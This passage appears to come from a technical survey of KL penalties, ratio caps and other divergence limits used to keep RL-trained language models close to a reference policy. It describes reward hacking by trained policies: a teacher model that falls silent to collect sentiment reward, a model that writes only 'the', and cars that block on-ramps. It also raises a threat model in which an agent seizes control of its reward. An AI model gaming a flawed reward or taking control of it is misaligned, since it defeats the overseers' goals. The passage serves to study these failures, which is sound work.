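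## The view that closeness to a reference policy is not safety

Conformal policy control, like the other methods described so far, treats a policy near the reference as safer than one far from it. Two papers dispute this for KL divergence, the distance that developers of language models usually penalise. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference is usually only an imitation of the policy people trust, so a learned policy can stay close to the reference while doing things the trusted policy never would. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine the reward rather than the reference. They prove that if the reward's errors are sometimes extreme enough, a policy very close to the reference can earn arbitrarily high measured reward and still be no more useful than the reference.

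### When the reference is an imitation

A search engine can use its production ranker, which is the policy it trusts, as the reference. For a language model, the trusted policy is usually a group of people, such as those who wrote the training text or example conversations. Nobody can look up how likely those people were to write each word, so developers train a model to predict what they would write and use that model as the reference.

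Here $\tau$ is the trusted policy, $\pi_0$ is its imitation and $\pi$ is the learned policy. Training a model to predict people's text makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_0)$ small, and a KL penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ small. But the developer wants a small $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, which would ensure that the learned policy rarely does what the trusted people almost never do. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two points that are both close to a third are close to each other. KL divergence doesn't obey it, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ can be large even when the other two divergences are small.

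Cohen and colleagues prove this with coins. The trusted coin never lands heads. The imitation and the learned policy are identical coins that land heads with probability $\epsilon/2$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln(1 - \epsilon/2) < \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \infty$$

The last value is infinite because the learned policy sometimes does something that the trusted policy never does. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the imitation lands heads 1% of the time, but its divergence from the trusted coin, averaged over the trusted coin's flips, is only 0.01 nats. The mistake barely raises prediction error because the trusted coin never lands heads.

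The infinite divergence overstates the problem in this example, since the learned policy still misbehaves only 1% of the time. Total variation distance, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality. So if both small divergences are at most $\epsilon$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the learned policy is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the trusted one in total variation, or 0.2 when $\epsilon = 0.02$. The coin example therefore matters mainly when even a 1% chance of some action is unacceptable.

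Larger budgets are more worrying. A policy that lands heads every time has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.01) = 4.6$ nats from the imitation, which lands heads by error 1% of the time. With a budget of 5 nats, an optimiser rewarded for heads can produce a policy that makes this error every time.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator must allow for such errors, so the problem is not limited to poor imitators.

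The imitator is Bayesian and considers every computer program that could be generating the trusted people's actions. It starts by giving each program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, which favors simple explanations. It then updates the weights on what it observes and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Theorists use this method, called Solomonoff induction, as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, though no computer can run it exactly.

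Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and suppose it happens now. Let $U$ be the utility function the agent maximizes, and $v$ any value below the highest expected utility available. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than $v$ while its total KL divergence from the imitator, from that moment to the end of the agent's life, is at most

$$\big[K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d\big] \ln 2$$

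in nats. $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the code that does the planning. (The published statement divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying. That version is also true, but looser than what the proof delivers.)

The proof alters every program to which the imitator assigns weight so that it behaves exactly as before until $E$ happens, then searches for actions that earn more than $v$. This change adds $\Delta$ bits, the sum in the brackets above, so each altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of its original. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so the data cannot change their relative weights. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that now maximize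 $U$. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximizer gives it, which limits the KL divergence to $\Delta \ln 2$.

The KL divergence this adds does not depend on how long the agent keeps acting. If the rider took 100 bits, the agent could switch to maximizing $U$ with a one-time increase of 69 nats. A developer who allows an average of 0.01 nats per token would allow that much after about 7,000 tokens. An agent can also imitate people perfectly, which adds no divergence, until something new happens, and then use the total allowed.

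More training data helps very little. It makes the events that are still unprecedented more complicated to describe, which raises $K(E)$. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a particular time step is itself a new event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite huge datasets.

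Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the policy would be harmful. They base this on earlier arguments that near-maximal reward often requires bad behavior, such as taking control of the reward. If the assumption holds, an agent capable enough to find the best policy within such a budget is dangerous, however trustworthy the people it imitates. The theorem applies to real language models only to the extent that, like the ideal imitator, they don't rule out simple behavior in new situations.

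### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested that resemblance with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. They had the model write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score, between 0 and 1, was the reward. The reference was Mixtral before this training.

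They began with the standard per-token KL penalty but could not tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the limit into the policy itself, as a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, or an average of 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.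 A limit of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to make silence permanent, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts without being part of the training:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base, 89% | Base, 96% |
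| Base model against 10 nats | Base, 85% | Base, 71% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82% | 10 nats, 86% |

By this measure, optimisation within a budget made the teacher worse than the reference, and a larger budget made it worse still. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget did not weaken the effect. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

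The evidence that the teacher moved further from people than from the model is indirect. Cohen and colleagues point out that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, but they did not measure how often that happens. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves one part of the theory untested. In the theorem, the dangerous behavior is simple because a short program can describe it as maximizing utility, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple in itself. They did only seven training runs, and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

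The Mixtral result is from 2024 and uses models that are now several generations old, but newer experiments support the broader point that a penalty toward the starting model may not stop an agent from exploiting a faulty reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a judge model that does not reason before scoring. It tested KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking, meaning high scores for bad answers, in every case.

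A penalty can also hold back a policy that was improving. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty shifted the model toward the right answers. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 cancelled that shift and lowered accuracy from 0.98 to 0.82, because the penalty pulled the model back to its initial mix of right and wrong answers.

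### Large measured rewards at little distance

Kwa and colleagues' argument would apply even if the reference were the trusted policy itself. They treat the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, so extreme values are rare but not very rare. Stock-market returns are a familiar example.

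Their first theorem states that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average measured reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. They construct it from the reference policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of a response that scores above it from $p_0(t)$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The probability of all other responses falls to compensate, and the relative probabilities among the responses above the threshold, and among the rest, stay the same.

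The new policy gets a reward of at least $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average. Its KL divergence is

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{p_0(t)} + \Big(1 - \frac{c}{t}\Big)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-p_0(t)}$$

The second term vanishes as $t$ grows. The first is roughly $c/t$ times $-\ln p_0(t)$. For a heavy-tailed reward, $-\ln p_0(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this term vanishes too.

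Suppose the reference policy's measured reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ of at least 1. Its average is then 1.5. With $c = 10$, the construction gives these values:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Ratio to the old probability | KL divergence (nats) | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 million | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 0.020 | 16.5 |
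| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 100 billion | 0.0024 | 16.5 |

A larger $c$ raises the average further, and a high enough threshold again makes the divergence negligible. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same construction would give a divergence of about 10 nats at every high threshold, because such large rewards would be far rarer under the reference policy.

Another of their theorems extends this to language models. Because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished response, one can choose the probabilities of whole responses as above, then work out the token probabilities that produce them.

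If true utility is light-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues assume, a policy's average true utility approaches the reference's as its KL divergence from the reference approaches zero. True utility therefore barely changes, and all the additional measured reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

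### No benefit is not the same as harm

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a policy that is about as useful as the one it replaced. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes the weak form. A company that adopted the policy in the last row of the table would have wasted its training budget, but one response in 10,000 would be strange and the rest would look as they did before.

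This reassurance depends on the assumption about utility. If rare responses can do extreme harm, the theorem also applies to the harm, and a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can have an arbitrarily large average loss. The two papers' evidence differs in the same way, since the silent teacher was judged worse than the reference.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that an agent rewarded for measured reward minus a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and true utility might then increase too. They expect trouble when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hit a target. With the divergence fixed, an agent can raise its measured reward most efficiently by making the rare errors more extreme, and it can offset the divergence this adds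 by letting ordinary responses get worse.

They produced an example by training a billion-parameter model with an adjustable penalty and a KL target of 0.5. They used the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, as the true utility. The measured reward was this score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and its measured reward passed a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

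With light-tailed errors the theory is much more favorable. If the error is also independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true utility grow without limit. Independence is a demanding condition, though. In one of their counterexamples, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The measured reward is exact when utility is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normally distributed error, averaging zero, when it is inside. The very highest measured rewards then nearly all come from responses inside that range. Selecting for them can never raise average utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their distributions imply 1, because among responses with large errors those at the top of the range score highest.)

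Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that utility and error are independent and reach a milder conclusion. In their formalisation, dependence does not change the kind of effect when both utility and error are light-tailed, but heavy-tailed error can make further optimisation counterproductive. The counterexample suggests that much depends on how error and utility are related.

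### The tails of real reward models

To see whether the heavy-tailed case occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, which is a light-tailed distribution. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

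Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling score. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would generate it with a probability of only $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain about 0.02 in average reward. Selecting Llama's higher-scoring responses would gain far more at the same distance.

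These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for those two models. They don't rule it out, because the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the tail of the measured reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Earlier work by OpenAI researchers found that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. This should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

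### Limits that respond to large ratios

In the table above, the KL divergence shrinks while the probability ratio grows from 10 million to 100 billion. A cap on the ratio rules out such changes. Since the measured reward in that example is never negative, a policy whose ratio is capped at 1.2 can have an average measured reward of at most 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, however heavy the tail.

There are also limits between the two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the importance ratio $w$:

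$$D_k(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{k-1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\big[w^k\big]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $k$ becomes KL divergence as $k$ approaches 1. At $k = 2$ it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as $k$ goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so limiting it caps that ratio. For the policies in the table, the divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 nats in the first row to 16.1 in the last. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed divergence budget of any order above 1 limits how far the average measured reward can rise. This prevents unlimited inflation of the measured reward but doesn't guarantee any real improvement.

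In their experiments, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger reward model to judge the results. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the larger reward model's score rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the larger reward model's score rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences, where the heavy tail came from the reward model's own weaknesses.

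Both tests used the same penalty weight for every order of Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues agree with Kwa and colleagues that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

Ratio caps are a weaker answer to Cohen and colleagues. A cap relative to an imitation limits harm to a multiple of the harm the imitation would do, including by mistake. Their proof also bounds every individual probability ratio by $2^\Delta$, so a cap looser than that would still allow the agent to maximize its utility function. Only a tight cap on the whole sequence of actions helps. In the teacher experiment, the policy could stay permanently silent within a limit of 20 nats but not 10. If the policy did little more than select silent conversations from those Mixtral could produce,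 Mixtral's probability of producing one was between one in 485 million and one in 22,000. A cap of 100 on the probability ratio for whole conversations would then have kept the policy's probability of permanent silence below one in 220.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator. The ordinary Bayesian imitator gives an action some probability if any plausible model of the trusted people does. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability any plausible model gives it.

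The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Suppose it keeps two models of a taxi driver at a junction. One gives probability 0.6 to turning left and 0.4 to turning right, while the other gives 0.5 to left, 0.45 to right and 0.05 to driving through a red light. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.4 and never runs the light. These probabilities add up to 0.9, so it asks the demonstrator what to do the remaining 10% of the time.

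The guarantee requires that one of the models be exactly right. If that model's initial weight is $w_\tau$ and $\alpha$ is below $\delta w_\tau$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model always stays among those the imitator keeps. The imitator's probability for each action, $\pi_{\text{pess}}(a)$, is then never higher than the demonstrator's, $\tau(a)$. This repairs the failure that the coins exposed, because lowering the probabilities in the denominator can only increase the divergence:

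$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pess}})$$

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within that budget of the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. The same inequality makes ratio caps sound again. If a policy takes each action at most 1.2 times as often as the pessimistic imitator does, it also takes each action at most 1.2 times as often as the demonstrator does.

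The price is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w_\tau} + 12\Big)$$

The sum is finite even over an infinite lifetime, so requests eventually become rare. They also tried the method on a toy problem where the imitator takes over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the agent, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this problem is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful for predicting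 how often such an agent would ask.

Nobody can yet run the method on a language model. It needs a list of possible demonstrators that includes the real one, and a way to keep track of all their weights. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even approximating it might require new ideas. They suggested that a group of separately trained models could be a step toward an approximation. But they were reluctant to rely on such a group where the worst outcomes are catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

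Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that works with existing models. Their algorithm takes several models and assumes that some number $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and computes the probability of that response under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them, and otherwise draws again. After $R$ failed attempts, it gives no answer.

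With three models, two of them assumed safe, a response with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1 would pass only 3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, for any definition of "unsafe". The guarantee holds separately for each prompt, but it fails if the models assumed safe are unsafe in the same way. The method is also useful only if those models often agree, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may give the same long text such different probabilities that the algorithm would often return no answer.

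### Better rewards instead of tighter limits

Other researchers try to remove the errors that make closeness necessary. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Such a reward is easy to arrange when the score has no natural scale, but it can introduce a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent whose reward ignores the size of very large gains and losses has no reason to avoid the largest losses. A bounded reward also doesn't answer Cohen and colleagues' argument, since the sentiment score in their experiment was never higher than 1.

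A reward model can also be fine-tuned to avoid overestimating the reward of unfamiliar responses, as in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but a policy trained with the pessimistic model resisted reward hacking even without the penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the reward model unchanged but penalizes the squared size of the policy's gradient during training. This favors policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The paper argues that the reward model tends to be more accurate around such policies, so the learned policy can move further from the reference than a KL penalty would allow. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the theory behind this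 assumes continuous actions and a true reward that varies smoothly, among other conditions. An automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong may not meet these conditions, and then neither the gradient penalty nor the KL penalty provides any information about which accepted answers are actually correct.

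## How much harm each measure of distance still permits

Limits on KL divergence and on the largest probability ratio both keep a policy close to the reference, but they allow very different amounts of harm. The difference is easy to miss because, as Prinster and colleagues observe, users want to keep risk below some level, while most training algorithms take a divergence budget or a penalty weight. Users then have to learn by trial and error how much risk each setting brings. For a single rare event, a short calculation gives the exact worst case under each limit.

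### An event with a probability of one in a million

Suppose the reference policy causes some harmful event with probability $p$, say one in a million, and the new policy causes it with probability $q$. To find the largest $q$ that each limit allows, we only need to compare two outcomes, harm and no harm. Grouping actions this way never increases any of these distances, and it leaves them unchanged if the new policy keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same. The two-outcome formula therefore gives the true maximum.

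For a ratio cap $\beta$, the bound proved earlier gives $q \le \beta p$. For a total variation distance of at most $D$, the definition gives $q \le p + D$.

With two outcomes, the chi-squared divergence is

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p} + \frac{(q-p)^2}{1-p} = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If it is at most $C$, then $q \le p + \sqrt{C\,p(1-p)}$. With $C = 100$, the square root is almost exactly 0.01.

The KL divergence, with the new policy first, is

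$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The terms $q \ln q$ and $(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ add up to at least $-\ln 2$, so a budget of $K$ nats implies

$$q \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For 10 nats this gives 77%, and solving the original equation numerically gives 76%. The table also includes cases where the event is rarer under the reference policy or never happens under it.

| Limit | One in a million under the reference | One in a billion | Never |
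|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 2 | 2 in a million | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 100 | 1% | 0.03% | 0 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% | 52% | 0 |

The sizes of these limits are arbitrary, so the table could be unfair to some of them. A fairer comparison sets the other three limits to the largest distances the ratio cap permits. With a cap of 2, the most extreme policy doubles the probability of half of the reference's behavior and drops the rest. Its total variation distance is 0.5, its chi-squared divergence is 1 and its KL divergence is 0.69 nats. As limits on their own, these values would let the one-in-a-million event happen up to 50%, 0.1% and 6.8% of the time, respectively. The ratio cap would let it happen at most two times in a million. To match that, a total variation limit would have to be one in a million,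 and a KL limit would have to be about 0.4 millionths of a nat. Either would leave almost no room to change the policy.

### Why the answers differ

Raising the event's probability from one in a million to 1% multiplies it by 10,000. This adds 0.01 to the total variation distance, 100 to the chi-squared divergence and 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. Total variation depends only on how much probability moves, not on how rare the event was. Chi-squared divergence multiplies the probability moved by the ratio, while KL divergence multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm grows slowly, so making the event a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to it.

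Whether a KL penalty keeps unlikely outcomes unlikely depends on the KL budget. An event with probability $p$ under the base policy can become certain once the budget reaches $\ln(1/p)$, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL penalty ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely, but the larger of the two budgets in their silent-teacher experiment was 20 nats, above this threshold.

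The order of the policies also matters, because KL divergence averages over the first policy's actions. With the new policy first, the harmful event has weight $q$, so making it common greatly increases the divergence. With the reference first, the event's weight is only one in a million, and the divergence is roughly $-\ln(1-q)$, which reflects only the probability that harmless actions lose. A limit of 10 nats then allows the event to happen 99.995% of the time. A limit of 0.01 nats allows it 1% of the time, compared with 0.16% when the new policy comes first. Imitation training also puts the trusted policy first, which is why the imitation in the coin example could err with so little penalty.

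If the reference never causes the event, $q/p$ is infinite for any positive $q$, and so are the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence with the new policy first. Any finite budget on either divergence therefore rules out the event. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation distance mainly for this reason. The protection applies to actions that a system physically cannot take or that its designers have removed. It applies less often to a language model, which normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

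### Total variation distance and the highest-scoring action

A total variation limit has a further weakness when an optimiser works under it. Cohen and colleagues consider the policy with the highest expected utility among those within a given total variation distance of the reference. They prove in Theorem 2 that any action this policy takes more often than the reference does is optimal according to the utility function.

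To see why, suppose the policy raised the probability of a suboptimal action above its reference value. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to an optimal one brings the suboptimal action closer to its reference probability, which reduces the distance by as much as raising the optimal action's probability can increase it. The new policy is still within the limit and has higher utility, so the original could not have been the best.

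The optimiser therefore shifts as much probability as the limit allows onto whatever scores highest. If the utility function is faulty, that may be exactly the action to avoid, and the theorem holds even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. In the earlier trading example, the system's most profitable plan would crash the market, and human traders would propose it once in a million times. With a total variation limit of 0.01, the highest-scoring policy follows that plan about 1% of the time. The same is true if no human would ever propose the plan but the system could still carry it out.

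### Limits on single steps multiply

The table treats each decision as a single action. For a language model, that action would be a whole response, but PPO and its relatives limit the ratio of each token. The ratio for the response is the product of the token ratios, so a cap of 1.01 per token allows a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, over 1,000 tokens. A harmful response with a probability of one in a million could then reach 2.1%. Keeping the factor for the whole response below 2 would require a cap of about 1.0007 per token.

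A 1% cap on each token's increase in probability lets a 1,000-token response become about 21,000 times as likely only if every token's probability can rise by the full 1%. This is possible if each token has a probability of about 0.986, which gives the whole response a probability of about one in a million. If instead the first token has a probability of one in a million and the others are certain to follow it, only the first can rise, and the response becomes at most 1% more likely. Per-token caps are therefore weakest against harm that builds up through many slightly unusual choices.

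The other distances also grow along a sequence:

| Limit per token | Over 1,000 tokens | One-in-a-million event can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 1.01 | Ratio of 21,000 | 2.1% |
| Total variation distance of 0.001 | Distance of 0.63 | 63% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.01 | Divergence of 21,000 | 14% |
| KL divergence of 0.01 nats | 10 nats | 76% |

KL divergences add up over successive steps. Total variation distance does too at first, but it levels off because it can't exceed 1. For chi-squared divergence, one plus the total is the product of one plus the divergence at each step.

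One remedy is to limit the distance over the whole sequence. Mao and colleagues limit the average distance so far, so later tokens may add less if earlier ones have added a lot. They also set stricter limits on early tokens. In their bound on the error of the surrogate objective, a change at token $t$ counts in proportion to the number of tokens still to come, so the first token of 1,000 counts 999 times as much as the second-to-last. Cohen and colleagues instead gave their teacher a total budget. For each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use, starting at one sixteenth, and the system then subtracted the chosen token's log-ratio from what remained. This budget keeps the total distance from growing with the length of the response, as it still can under Mao and colleagues' limit.

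### Similar actions, different situations

When actions affect later situations, a policy that acts much like the reference policy at each moment can still end up in harmful situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The measured reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the trained policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its doses looked similar at any given moment, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

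A theorem in the same paper shows that this problem affects nearly every penalty on action distances. The theorem covers any penalty that is an increasing function of a distance from a broad family, which includes KL and chi-squared divergence. For any such penalty and any imperfect correlation between measured and true reward, there is a task in which some policy scores higher than the reference on penalised measured reward but lower on true reward.

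In a situation like the one in the proof, a machine almost always starts out working, and each step carries some risk of a permanent fault. The reference policy causes the fault with probability 1% per step and the new policy with probability 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time in which the machine works falls from a half to a third. Yet the total variation distance between the two policies' actions is only 0.01, and the KL divergence is 0.004 nats. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 and reducing both risks in proportion makes these distances arbitrarily small, but the share still falls from about a half to about a third.

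The alternative is to measure the distance between the situations that the policies visit. Define the occupancy measure of a policy as the share of discounted time it spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big]$$

A policy's average reward per step is the mean reward under this distribution, so all the bounds for a single event apply to it directly. If the policy spends at most twice as large a share of its time on each combination of situation and action as the reference does, it also spends at most twice as large a share in harmful situations, however long the task. In the machine example, the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures is about 0.11, compared with 0.01 between the actions taken while the machine works. The divergence between occupancy measures does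 not vanish as the discount factor approaches 1.

Measuring distance by the situations a policy reaches, rather than the actions it takes, can also leave the policy more freedom. Two routes to the same place may involve completely different actions but end in the same situation, so the time after arrival adds nothing to the distance.

### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues use this distance to bound the damage from a faulty reward. They call the measured reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\kappa$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Under normal driving, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. But when they trained self-driving cars to maximize it in a traffic simulator, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

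Let $V$ and $\tilde V$ be a policy's average true and measured reward per step, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

$$\frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\tilde V(\pi) - \tilde V(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

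provided that the new policy never visits anything the reference doesn't.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, then subtracts $\kappa$ times the true reward from the measured one. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference and has variance $1-\kappa^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Applying this to the remainder gives the theorem, and applying it to the indicator of a harmful event, which has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives the chi-squared bound used in the first table.

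Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25. The penalty is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the measured reward has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations.

Improvement is hard to guarantee when the proxy is weak. By the same inequality, the measured reward can rise by at most the square root of the divergence. The theorem guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if the measured reward rises by more than $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times that maximum. This threshold is 60% of the maximum for a correlation of 0.8 and 95% for a correlation of 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive.

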